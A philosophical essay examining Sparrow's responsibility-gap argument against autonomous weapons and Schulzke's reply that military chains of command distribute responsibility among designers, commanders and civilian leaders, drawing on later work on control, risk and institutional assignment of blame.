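# Schulzke's "Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility" and the responsibility gap

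## Sparrow's argument that no one can be held responsible

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes a harm that someone should answer for, but no one can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that autonomous weapons create such a gap when they do what would otherwise count as a war crime, and that using them is therefore wrong. Marcus Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replied that the military chain of command already spreads responsibility across a weapon's creators and its military and civilian superiors.

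An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes landmines and some existing missile defence systems under this definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of a group of government experts at the United Nations, also includes weapons for which a person has specified the kind of target. Sparrow's argument uses a more demanding sense of autonomy, which landmines fall far short of. It concerns machines that act on reasons, where those reasons depend on internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, and where the machine can revise those states in light of experience.

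*Jus in bello* is the body of moral and legal rules on how a war may be fought, such as the rule that soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians. It does not cover whether anyone may start the war. "Responsibility" has several meanings, which *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, separates with the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She is causally responsible because she is part of the chain of events, but that alone does not make her blameworthy. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would also bear backward-looking responsibility, meaning she would be a proper target of blame or punishment for what had happened. Whether or not there is an accident, her job gives her a forward-looking responsibility to check the tubes for cracks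 and see that the room is sealed.

The gap concerns only backward-looking responsibility. Nobody in this debate denies that machines have human makers with duties of care, but it is in doubt whether anyone meets the conditions for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists these conditions as a causal connection to the outcome, the ability to know and consider the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. On the Cambridge chapter's reading, Matthias and Sparrow also require control over events after one has set them in motion.

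The phrase comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), whose examples are mostly civilian. Matthias argues that responsibility follows control, and that a manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator through a manual specifying what the machine will do. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible; otherwise the operator is. Neither rule fits a machine that keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers by those records, until one day it drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sensible and correctly implemented, and that the fatal decision drew on data the vehicle had gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over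 the vehicle to take responsibility for what it did.

Matthias thought it was unrealistic to give up such machines and concluded that law and morality would have to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow, who does not use that phrase or cite Matthias, came to the opposite practical conclusion about weapons.

### The argument and its first premise

Sparrow works by elimination. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

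1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for each death in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it is unfair to hold its designers and programmers responsible.
3. It is also unfair to hold responsible the commander who ordered its use.
4. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So using autonomous weapons violates a requirement of just war, and is wrong.

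Sparrow leaves the fifth step unstated. He examines three candidates one at a time and does not argue that the list is complete. Schulzke bases part of his reply on this.

Sparrow's main reason for the first premise is respect for the enemy. He thinks the least we owe people killed in war is for somebody to answer for the decision to kill them, and that an army that cannot offer even this treats its enemies like vermin. The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. He also argues from consequences. If no one can identify the people responsible for war crimes, there is no one to prosecute, and he expects the conduct of wars to suffer badly as a result. The rules of *jus in bello* also need to apply to someone, since a duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians means little unless it is possible to say who failed in it. Sparrow even explains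 the wrong of anti-personnel mines in these terms, saying that when armies use them, nobody takes responsibility for the decision about who dies.

Read strictly, the premise would condemn almost any war, since some deaths in every war are nobody's fault. Sparrow briefly grants that accidents happen and are regrettable failures to live up to justice, but he rules out a weapon only if its nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold individuals responsible for the casualties it causes. A single baffling atrocity therefore cannot establish his conclusion. He has to show that the difficulty recurs, and trace it to a permanent feature of the weapon, its autonomy, rather than to bad luck.

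Sparrow's example is nevertheless a single atrocity. An aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signaled that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no malfunction, targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the system decided with full knowledge of the situation and the likely results. It also had reasons for the attack. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, aimed to frighten the enemy troops looking on, or sought revenge for other robots lost in battle. None of these reasons would justify the act, and a human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge.

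Sparrow's stipulations are meant to rule out simple answers. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the later debate, distinguishes "easy cases", such as an engineer who deliberately programs a weapon to hit civilians, from "hard cases", where the weapon does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Sparrow wants a hard case, but it is not obvious that he has one. He explains in a footnote that the machine's reasons need not be thoughts inside it. They may be an observer's way of describing an algorithm that weighs battlefield factors, and ordinary military objectives, such as preserving friendly forces or attacking enemy morale, might lead it to kill prisoners. This makes the example less fanciful, but whoever gave an armed aircraft the objective of attacking enemy morale, with no bar on killing prisoners, looks careless, and Sparrow has no objection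 to blaming careless programmers.

### Programmers, commanders and machines

Sparrow gives two reasons not to hold the programmers responsible if they were not negligent. First, they may have told the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the people who deploy it anyway take on the responsibility. Second, and more importantly, a system that learns from its surroundings may come to make choices that reflect its experience as much as its original program. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

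The point about disclosure shifts responsibility to the commander, so it does not create a gap. Sparrow's argument therefore depends on whether the commander can escape responsibility. A good objection is that the commander should be held responsible, which Sparrow reports is the policy armed forces prefer. An officer who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells may land off target, accepts that risk in giving the order, and answers for the people they kill. By the same reasoning, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon should answer for the people it kills.

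Sparrow concedes that the comparison might hold if autonomy meant only that nobody can reliably predict what the weapon will do, but he argues that it must mean more. Supporters of these weapons advertise them as smart, meaning more likely than ordinary bombs to hit what the commander wants hit. If autonomy were just unpredictability, a more autonomous weapon would be less trustworthy, and the advertising would make no sense. These weapons are different because they choose their own targets, and orders influence what they do without determining it. Sparrow argues that once a machine really chooses, the commander has no control over the choice, so it is unfair to punish him for it.

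This is probably the weakest part of Sparrow's argument. A weapon can be more reliable than a bomb over a thousand attacks and still be unpredictable in any one of them. Matthias makes much the same distinction about elevators, where good average performance doesn't rule out a particular error. So the claim that smart weapons are reliable does not show that their autonomy is more than unpredictability, and Sparrow admits that the sense in which the machine "could" attack something else must stay "somewhat mysterious". Without a clearer account of that sense, the comparison with artillery holds and the commander remains responsible. Sparrow could appeal to his general principle that an autonomous agent is the author of its own acts, which blocks the attribution of responsibility to others. But he calls this an oversimplification in a footnote, because other people can share responsibility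 for the circumstances in which an agent acts or for helping it to act, and this concession brings him closer to Schulzke's position.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself, which Sparrow takes seriously. To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a fit object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment, which means it must at least be conceivable to punish them. Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages, confining it, or destroying it would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. A mechanical fault in the robot would not satisfy a grieving relative. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to fight without risking anyone who matters morally. Sparrow believes machines will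 never reach that point, though his argument requires only that they will not do so in the foreseeable future. Governments seem to agree with him on the practical point, since the provisionally accepted wording in the draft text of the GGE on LAWS includes a statement that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines.

### Between tool and moral agent

Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to explain how a machine could be too independent for its commander to be responsible for it, yet unable to be responsible for itself. Children make their own decisions, and the adults who send them into battle do not control them. But children do not fully understand the moral meaning of what they do, so it is not appropriate to punish them either. The problem is that children can act on their own and so might do something other than what they were sent to do. Sparrow insists that this is different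 from being unreliable, since a child assassin may well be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height.

Sparrow therefore describes a scale of autonomy. Things at the bottom have little or no autonomy and only play a causal role in events, so whoever put them in place is responsible for the outcome. Full moral agents are at the top. They are responsible for their own actions and have moral claims on others. The region between has no sharp boundaries and contains things that are too complex for their actions to count as someone else's, but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. Sparrow can easily imagine machines becoming complex enough to enter this middle region, but finds it hard to imagine them becoming full moral agents.

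The Cambridge chapter uses the same example to argue against Sparrow. An officer gives a child a weapon, and the child kills civilians. Most people would say that the officer is responsible, because he knew that something terrible might follow and that he would be unable to control it. This is surely the more natural verdict, and Sparrow's statement that no one is responsible for such deaths is hard to accept as it stands. Sparrow could make the weaker claim that blaming the officer for sending children to fight is different from blaming him for this killing as though he had ordered it. But that would leave a narrower gap than the one Sparrow set out to show.

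Armies could simply rule that the commander is always held responsible, and Sparrow does not deny this. He objects that they would then sometimes punish officers for acts they had no control over. He therefore concludes that armies must choose between wronging the people the weapon kills, by holding no one responsible, and wronging the officer who takes the blame.

### Existing weapons and human approval

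Sparrow's argument concerns weapons more autonomous than those that existed in 2007. He describes cruise missiles that pick a target on arrival and a planned munition that would search 33 square miles for something to attack, but he holds that existing systems are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, so their users are responsible for them in the ordinary way. The responsibility gap opens as weapons become more autonomous, but he does not say at what point.

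An army might try to avoid the responsibility gap by having a person approve every strike. Sparrow accepts that this would work in the short to medium term, and the manager of the US Army's main robotics project assured him that it was the plan. But Sparrow does not expect it to last. Combat, especially in the air, may soon move too fast for a human to make the decision. The communication links that carry the approval are an obvious target for jamming or attack. And a weapon that has to wait for permission is at a disadvantage against one that does not, so once one country drops the requirement, the others have a strong incentive to follow. Even while the requirement lasts, approval can come to mean little. Sparrow describes a cockpit display on which software marks each aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot who fires is still responsible if the marking was wrong.

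Events since then have partly supported his view. In October 2025 the ICRC reported that human operators who could intervene still supervised almost all autonomous weapons in real time, and that militaries generally used these weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Being able to call off an attack already gives an operator less control than having to approve it. The exceptions are recent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack about two years earlier in which ten Ukrainian drones came down on a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, with AI identifying the targets. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded. Kramer (2026) reports in *The New York Times* that the three dead included a 19-year-old student.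 Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey explain in *Asia Times* that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to the petrol station, and its software then chose the exact target, probably the propane tanks.

As Sparrow predicted, people no longer approved each strike in either attack, but neither closely resembles his example of the bombing of surrendering soldiers. People chose the field and the petrol station, and the software picked out objects there of a kind it could recognise. By Sparrow's standard, that is close to artillery, and whoever ordered the attacks is responsible for the deaths.

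## How Schulzke distributes responsibility through the chain of command

Schulzke argues that people can be held responsible for weapons much more independent than the drones used near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, as long as those weapons operate inside a military chain of command. A political scientist who wrote his doctorate on soldiers' ethical decisions, he made this argument in a reply to Sparrow in *Philosophy & Technology* (volume 26, issue 2, pages 203–219). Two years earlier, in *Robots as weapons in just wars* (2011), he had argued that robots can show at least as much restraint as human soldiers if they are programmed to fire only on the most clearly hostile targets, though he advised against using them for counterinsurgency, where they might alienate the local people.

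In outline, the reply to Sparrow runs as follows.

1. A military hierarchy constrains the autonomy of those who serve in it.
2. It also distributes responsibility among people who make decisions at different levels.
3. An army can employ an autonomous weapon as an agent within this hierarchy.
4. Responsibility for what the weapon does then falls on its creators and on its military and civilian superiors.

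Schulzke makes these claims himself, but matching them to Sparrow's premises takes some reconstruction. His conclusion contradicts Sparrow's claims about the designers and the commander. It also contradicts Sparrow's unstated assumption that only the designers, the commander and the machine could be responsible, because Schulzke adds civilian leaders. Schulzke does not count the machine among the responsible parties, so he can agree with Sparrow that it bears no responsibility. He can also accept the requirement that someone fairly answer for each death in a just war, since he offers a way to meet it.

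The claim about constrained autonomy challenges Sparrow's underlying principle that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. Soldiers are an obvious difficulty for that principle. In *The Soldier's Share*, a later defence of a similar view, Schieman points out that soldiers fight for the ends of a political community and not strictly for their own. If Sparrow's account of autonomy is right, he says, "no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war". Sparrow could reply in two ways, both compatible with Schulzke's view. He could accept Schieman's conclusion, but then a weapon under orders presumably isn't autonomous either. Or he could insist that soldiers are autonomous, in which case their commanders often share responsibility for autonomous acts.

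The comparison with soldiers is limited, however, because armies constrain soldiers partly by threatening to punish them, and Sparrow argued that punishing a machine makes no sense. An autonomous weapon can be constrained only by its programming and by decisions about where and when to send it. Schulzke's 2011 article suggests that these constraints may work better than threats do on frightened or angry people, but they are of a different kind, and whether a weapon could break them matters later.

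Schulzke's position is also unusual in the later debate. Oimann finds that writers who deny the responsibility gap mainly compare autonomous weapons to conventional weapons, while those who believe in it compare them to soldiers. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) is closer to the usual denial. It places AI in a long line of technologies, from artillery to precision missiles, that have moved the people who use force further from the harm, and holds that the moral structure governing force stays the same. Schulzke denies the gap even though he treats the weapon as an agent within the ranks. This spares him from having to persuade Sparrow that a very sophisticated weapon is just a tool.

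### The surrendering soldiers

If responsibility is distributed in Sparrow's example of the bombed column, it should be possible to name the people who bear it and say what each decided. Schulzke's list suggests at least four people, though the details of their decisions are again a reconstruction.

The designer decided which considerations the aircraft would weigh, whether the burden of guarding prisoners could count as a reason to kill them, and how far experience could change its priorities. The field commander sent the aircraft against the column and set the limits of the mission. Schieman describes the "fire control measures" armies already use to set such limits, which restrict fire by time, place, phase of the operation and sometimes type of target. Senior commanders accepted the aircraft into service, decided how much testing was enough and wrote the doctrine for its use. A civilian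 leader approved the programme and sent the armed forces to war with the aircraft without requiring a person to approve each strike.

Although none of these people decided to kill the surrendering soldiers, each made a decision that contributed to their deaths and could have decided differently.

Sparrow's own later paper, *Robots and Respect* (2016), makes it easier to accuse officers of carelessness, because it explains how hard it is for a machine to tell when an enemy is no longer a legitimate target. A gravely wounded soldier may look just like one lying in ambush. A warship holed below the waterline, its whole crew busy keeping it afloat, may have the same radar profile as one that is still fighting. Officers who know this and still send an autonomous weapon against ground troops are seriously to blame if it kills people who have given up.

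The aircraft in the 2007 example did not make this mistake, though, and it was not malfunctioning. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) complain that many replies to Sparrow replace this machine with a more manageable one without saying so. Sparrow was worried about a robot that can reject its programmed rules, which a robot with an unbreakable rule against killing prisoners cannot do. They compare building in such a rule to shutting the robot in an inescapable box, which solves the practical problem by avoiding the philosophical one.

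This complaint counts against Schulzke if he means a constraint that the weapon cannot break, but not if he means the kind that soldiers are under, since soldiers sometimes disobey. On the second reading, though, the constraint has failed in Sparrow's example, and Schulzke's answer depends entirely on distributing responsibility. He would have to say that the superiors are responsible for the massacre because they put an agent capable of it in a position to carry it out.

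Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, comes close to saying this. He holds that in almost all cases some human is "ultimately and obviously responsible" for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. His claim depends mostly on the word "everything". Sparrow agrees that the commander is responsible for launching the aircraft, but denies that this makes the commander responsible for a killing that the aircraft chose.

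Still, the absence of a malfunction helps Sparrow less than he seems to think. If a part had broken, the designers could say that the aircraft had not behaved as designed. They lose this excuse if it was working properly, because then somebody built it to be able to kill prisoners to save resources. Their remaining excuse is that the aircraft acquired its priorities after it left the factory, in a way nobody could have foreseen. In that case, Schulzke's four people took a risk, and it is an open question whether they had enough control over the outcome to be blamed for it.

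### Three meanings of "distributed"

Himmelreich lists Schulzke among the writers who think responsibility for autonomous weapons might be shared. But people can share responsibility in different ways, and Schulzke's reply to the responsibility gap is much better on some readings of "shared" than on others.

Oimann rejects the simplest way to distribute responsibility, which is to divide a fixed amount for each death among the people involved. She argues that no outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, and that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because more people become involved. This seems right, since otherwise an officer could reduce his guilt by getting more colleagues to sign the order. Dividing a fixed amount would also be a problem for Schulzke. In an ordinary war crime, the soldier who does the killing bears a large share. If a machine takes the soldier's place,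 nobody bears that share unless the superiors are held responsible for more than they ordered.

Oimann quotes a contrasting view from the philosophers Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer. They argue that when many people each contribute slightly to something morally significant, it is fitting to hold them all to account "to a relatively small degree each". This doesn't require a fixed total of responsibility, since the degree could depend on the size of each person's contribution and not on how many others there are. But their view is uncomfortable when applied to a long chain of command, because if every contribution to the bombing was small, the right response to a massacre of prisoners would be to blame a great many people mildly. That isn't a gap in the strict sense, because each of them is responsible for something, but it may still be less than Sparrow thinks the relatives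 of the dead are owed.

Schulzke's argument is better read as claiming that several people can each be responsible for the same outcome without reducing one another's responsibility. Schieman illustrates this with Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi, and shot her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had enlisted Green on a "moral waiver" that set aside his criminal record. Before the murders he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and his superiors kept him on duty. Schieman argues that the blame they deserve for this negligence is more or less independent of the blame Green deserves for his crimes, so neither reduces the other.

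On this reading, the superiors' responsibility never depended on the soldier's, so it survives if a machine replaces the soldier. But Schieman also says that we might think Green's superiors negligent even if he had killed nobody. This suggests that they are to blame for leaving a dangerous man armed and on duty, while Green is to blame for the murders. If a machine had committed the murders, the superiors would be just as blameworthy for leaving it armed, but there would be nobody to blame for the murders in the way Green is. Schieman thinks commanders are directly responsible for the killing, because command is how a political community controls the violence done on its behalf. Schulzke needs a similar argument, because without one he has shown that many people are to blame for something, but not that any of them is to blame for the killing.

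Writers on organisations speak of the problem of many hands when many people have contributed to a harm and it is unclear how to allocate responsibility among them. According to Oimann, Dennis Thompson first used the expression about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. Part of the problem is practical, because outsiders often cannot find out who did what. This is less of a difficulty with armies, since ranks and written orders help to show who made which decision. Oimann argues, however, that the problem is also normative, and that perfect knowledge of everyone's contribution would not solve it. It can seem right to hold the organisation responsible and yet unfair to hold any of its members responsible for what it did.

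Oimann distinguishes the problem of many hands from a responsibility gap, because in a case of many hands the group is still a responsible agent. Since the number of people involved does not create the gap, adding more people will not close it. To answer Sparrow, Schulzke has to show that at least one of the people involved meets the conditions for blame.

### Responsibility that institutions assign

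A third way to distribute responsibility is for an institution to assign it. Smith's (2022) *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* develops this idea most fully. Smith thinks autonomous weapons will almost certainly lead to responsibility gaps as long as we look for an individual whose own moral contribution makes him responsible. He proposes that we start with institutions instead, and hold a person responsible when an institution fairly assigns him responsibility.

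His main reason is that the usual approach unfairly burdens the people nearest to the weapon. He imagines a drone that goes ahead of a human team to clear a room, classifies the person inside as a combatant in a split second, and kills them. The commander can't easily process the drone's sensor data, and the drone calculates too fast for anyone to follow, so it's unreasonable to expect the commander to step in every time it is wrong. Meanwhile, people with more power and more time to think bear no responsibility. Smith has seen the computer simulations that defence consultants use to study tactics. These simulations indirectly help determine what equipment and doctrine his students will have, but they contain no civilians. The consultants' contribution to any later death is too indirect for ordinary moral blame, and Smith thinks it deeply unfair that they escape while a new lieutenant answers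 for everything.

Smith proposes that we stop treating responsibility as one thing that a person either has or lacks. Criminal liability, civil liability, career damage and public disapproval are separate consequences, and an institution can assign them to different people. For example, the company that designed the weapon might have to compensate the victims, while the commander loses the chance of promotion and someone else faces criminal charges. To find a fair arrangement, Smith borrows the veil of ignorance from the political philosopher John Rawls, asking what rules people would choose if they did not know what position they would hold in the system. Someone who expected to be a general or an executive might choose rules that protect generals and executives, but someone who might turn out to be the lieutenant would insist that designers, procurement officials and politicians face consequences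 too, though they would not insist on exempting the lieutenant.

This fits Schulzke's description of the hierarchy as a system for distributing responsibility, and it gives him a way to include civilian leaders and contractors whose part in any particular death is remote. But Sparrow's complaint that it is unfair to punish a commander for something he could not control also applies to assigned responsibility. Smith has to answer that a rule is fair if people would choose it from behind the veil. That is plausible for compensation and lost promotions, which we often impose on people who are not really at fault. It is much less plausible for a war crimes conviction, because a lieutenant who did not know his future position might well refuse to risk prison for something he could not have prevented. Assigned responsibility can therefore give the victims' families money, an explanation and a public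 penalty for someone, but it does not establish that anyone deserves blame for the deaths, which is what Sparrow was asking for.

### Design and use

Oimann makes probably the most important objection to replies of this type. She directs it at Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, and at Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who argue that engineers and organisations can be held responsible because of duties they had in advance. She thinks these writers miss how narrow the alleged gap is. Sparrow and others who believe in it are asking whether the individuals who *use* an autonomous weapon are morally responsible for what it does. Designers do have responsibilities, but these cannot replace the responsibility of users, just as a rifle manufacturer's duty to make a safe rifle doesn't relieve the person who fires it of responsibility for the shot.

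This is a serious problem for the part of Schulzke's reply that concerns the weapon's creators, but a less serious one for the rest. Oimann counts commanders, operators and political authorities as users, so the military and civilian superiors on Schulzke's list qualify. Her account of ordinary hierarchies also supports him. Subordinates have some discretion, which weakens the causal connection between an order and its result, yet moral responsibility "still flows upward in the chain of command", so a weaker causal connection does not by itself excuse a superior.

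Even for the creators, design and use are less separate than the rifle example suggests. Oimann observes that with autonomous weapons, developers make some of the critical targeting decisions that only users used to make. Commanders may also be able to adjust a weapon's parameters during a deployment, which is a little like designing it. If the developers of Sparrow's aircraft specified that it could weigh the burden of guarding prisoners against their lives, they made part of the decision about whom to kill in every surrender the aircraft would encounter, which goes beyond supplying a dangerous product.

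Oimann does not think this settles the matter, because it is still unclear whether and how developers can be responsible for the outcomes of weapons they helped build. The answer probably depends on where the fatal priority came from. If developers wrote it into the system, it's fair to treat them as having taken part in the targeting. If the aircraft learned it in combat, the developers chose only how it would learn, and Sparrow's comparison with parents whose children have left home starts to apply.

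### Sparrow's later position

Sparrow does not discuss Schulzke in *Robots and Respect*, but he revisits the argument that Schulzke attacked. He admits that it has been controversial and suspects it depends on a "richer and more demanding" idea of autonomy than the one he now uses. His new definition covers any weapon that can find and choose targets without human oversight and is complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. He says that some of the weapons then in early development would probably have no agency and would arguably just transmit the intentions of the people who command their use. He and Schulzke have little left to disagree about for those weapons. Sparrow still thinks that a machine with enough agency, or a good enough imitation of it, could make it problematic to hold its operators responsible.

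Sparrow's case for a ban no longer rests on the responsibility gap, however. He compares using autonomous weapons to mutilating corpses, which causes the dead no suffering but is a war crime because it expresses contempt for their humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared social attitudes, and Sparrow takes the widespread revulsion at killer robots as evidence that using them would express it. Distributing responsibility doesn't answer this objection, because Sparrow can grant that the officer who launches the weapon does the killing and still say that killing her enemies this way disrespects them. He accepts that relying on convention makes his case weaker than critics of these weapons would like. He thinks the objection would eventually lapse if the campaign for a ban failed and people got used to robots that kill, as they got used to artillery and submarines.

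## Whether commanders control what autonomous weapons do

Schulzke can name the superiors who stand behind an autonomous weapon, but that does not help if Sparrow is right that they have no control over its choices. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, grants Sparrow that responsibility requires control and argues that commanders have enough of it. He defines what he calls robust tracking control. A person has control over whether an outcome occurs if:

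1. there is an order she can give, such that
2. if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
3. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

"Order" covers any instruction that sets the weapon to work, such as a description of the mission in a form the machine can process. The second clause excludes cases where the outcome followed the order only by luck. The third excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway. The definition doesn't depend on what the commander wanted, so she can control an outcome she never intended. Himmelreich doesn't try to settle which situations count as similar. He also presents the conditions as sufficient for control but not necessary, so someone who fails to meet them might still have control in some other sense.

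An order to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, given to a reliable weapon, easily meets this standard. An order to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets does not give the commander control over the bombing of any one target, because in some similar situations the weapon would have chosen a different target, or none. Himmelreich calls the bombing of a specific target a particular outcome. He says the commander does control the probabilistic outcome, in which the weapon bombs some target or none.

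As worded, the probabilistic outcome is almost trivial, because the weapon will bomb some target or none whatever anyone does. Himmelreich adds in a footnote that the weapon is deployed either way, but then controlling the outcome seems to amount only to controlling the launch, and Sparrow never denied that commanders control that. The idea works better when Himmelreich puts it in terms of risk.

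Suppose, as an invented example, that a commander can order an autonomous aircraft to patrol a valley, with a 2% risk that it will carry out a wrongful strike, and that there is no risk unless she gives the order. If the outcome in question is the wrongful strike itself, the third clause holds but the second fails, because 98 out of 100 such patrols involve no wrongful strike. Her order makes a wrongful strike more likely, but she does not control whether one happens. If the outcome is instead that people in the valley face a 2% risk, she controls it completely, because they face it whenever she gives the order and never when she doesn't. She still does not control whether a particular patrol goes wrong, or who dies if it does.

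If a general orders 200 of these patrols, and the risks are independent, the probability of at least one wrongful strike is about 98%. The general therefore comes close to controlling whether a wrongful strike happens, although no officer who launches a single patrol does. Himmelreich does not make this point, but it helps Schulzke's argument because it gives a reason beyond their rank to hold senior people responsible.

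### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich sets out three claims that cannot all be true: the commander does not control the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for the particular bombing. Some philosophers reject the first claim by using a weaker notion of control. Others reject the second, for example because they think people can be responsible for how things happen to turn out. Himmelreich rejects the third, which is a drawback of his view. He thinks the commander is, strictly speaking, responsible for taking the risk and not for the bombing.

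Himmelreich defends this with the case of a killer who operates a machine that randomly kills one of two victims. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but he is obviously responsible, and Himmelreich thinks this is partly because the killer controls whether either of them dies. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the machine is certain to kill someone, while the patrol might kill no one.

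Himmelreich's other example is closer. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber who will otherwise die, but the climber and one ranger are killed. The commander has to answer for the decision, which means explaining it and perhaps apologising, even if she is not to blame. Whether she is to blame depends on things like the evidence she had and whether she was reckless.

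This gives Schulzke only part of what he needs, because Sparrow wanted someone to answer for the deaths as well as the risk. Suppose fifty officers each send one patrol through a valley like the one above, and one patrol ends in a massacre. All fifty controlled the same 2% risk, and Himmelreich does not claim that the result affects how responsible they are. The relatives of the dead can ask the unlucky officer why she took the risk, but they could ask the other forty-nine the same question.

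Himmelreich's version of the bombing also differs from Sparrow's. His drone wrongly identifies the surrendering soldiers as legitimate targets, whereas Sparrow's aircraft recognises that they have surrendered and bombs them anyway. Himmelreich calls these an error of belief and an error of intent, and argues that the commander takes the risk of both when she deploys the weapon. That seems right about control, but responsibility may also require that she could have foreseen the error. Testers can measure how often a system mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighting ones. They would find it much harder to estimate how likely a system that recognises surrender is to kill prisoners anyway. Himmelreich replies that any commander knows things can go wrong, for whatever reason, and that we should expect more foresight when more is at stake. But a commander who knows only that something might go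 wrong can't tell a 2% risk from a 20% risk, and that difference may decide whether she was reckless.

### Who had a choice

In another footnote, Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who had a real choice, at least between deploying the weapon, which risks harm, and not deploying it, which doesn't. Few decisions in war are like this. If the aircraft stays on the ground, the enemy column may shell a town the next day. The commander still has some control, because she chooses which risk people face, but she is harder to blame if she chose the smaller risk.

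It also matters who made the choice. Suppose a colonel orders a lieutenant to launch the patrol. The lieutenant meets Himmelreich's conditions if the patrol would not happen without her, but not if the colonel would give the job to someone else, because then people in the valley would face the same risk whatever she did. The colonel meets them if lieutenants obey and nobody above him would have insisted on the patrol. If a minister would have insisted, we should look to the minister. This fits Schulzke's aim of extending responsibility to civilian leaders.

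But being replaceable doesn't excuse the lieutenant. A soldier who shoots prisoners on orders can't excuse himself by saying that another soldier would have done it. The conditions in Himmelreich's definition are only sufficient, so they don't imply that the lieutenant isn't responsible, but they don't explain why she is. He avoids the problem by assuming an idealised army in which the domains of control at different ranks don't overlap. Schulzke's argument is about responsibility that several ranks share, and Himmelreich leaves open what difference it makes that real armies decide things collectively.

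Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, centres his account on the hierarchy. He accepts that military robots have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency but denies that they act independently of people. Humans initiate, supervise and manage what the robots do, so he thinks we should attribute the result to a collaboration with humans in charge. According to Oimann, Nyholm compares this to a child who gardens at a parent's suggestion while the parent watches to make sure the child does it properly. The robot may do most of the work, but people would change its software or stop using it if it behaved badly, and Nyholm counts this as indirect control.

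"Collaboration" may be too generous a word, since it is doubtful that a weapon shares anyone's goals. Nyholm's argument depends mainly on supervision, though, and the weapons that worry Sparrow are barely supervised. A parent can stop a child who is about to pull up the wrong plant, but an army that rewrites its software after a massacre can only prevent another one. The army's control is over whether to keep using a type of weapon, and it is held mostly by the people who test and approve weapons, not the officer who launches one.

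### Soldier or tool

Schulzke compares an autonomous weapon to a soldier under orders. Schieman calls it a tool, "albeit a rather sophisticated one", and says that whoever uses it answers directly for what it does, as with existing smart weapons. His example is the US Navy's Captor, an undersea mine that entered service in the late 1970s. When a submarine triggered it, it launched a torpedo that homed in on sound, and the Navy said the mine could tell Soviet attack submarines from other ships. Like every system, it must have had some error rate, so the people who deployed it were responsible for putting it where it was least likely to hit civilian ships, and for deciding whether there was any reason to sink a Soviet submarine.

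Captor could recognise one kind of noise and attack the thing making it, so its users did not have to worry about its values. Schieman admits that this will be less true of more capable weapons. When soldiers lose contact with headquarters, their commander trusts them to work out what she would want, and it would have been absurd to trust Captor that way. Schieman expects that commanders will have to balance the restrictions they place on equipment against those they place on people. He advises treating more capable weapons rather like teenagers, by giving them less freedom than their apparent abilities would justify. The US Navy already does something similar with Aegis, a system that defends ships against aircraft and missiles. Aegis can operate fully autonomously, but the Navy generally reserves that mode for last-ditch defence at close range. Against more distant threats, Aegis recommends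 targets and a person decides whether to attack them.

Human soldiers may also have less control than the comparison suggests. Oimann cites research by Merel Ekelhof on a manned F-16 attacking a military base with GPS-guided bombs. Other staff plan the mission and approve the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the right area, enters the coordinates and releases the bomb, without needing to see the target. Many people already share control over this attack, much as Schulzke describes, and there is no obvious gap in responsibility. But one of those people chose the target, which is the step an autonomous weapon takes over.

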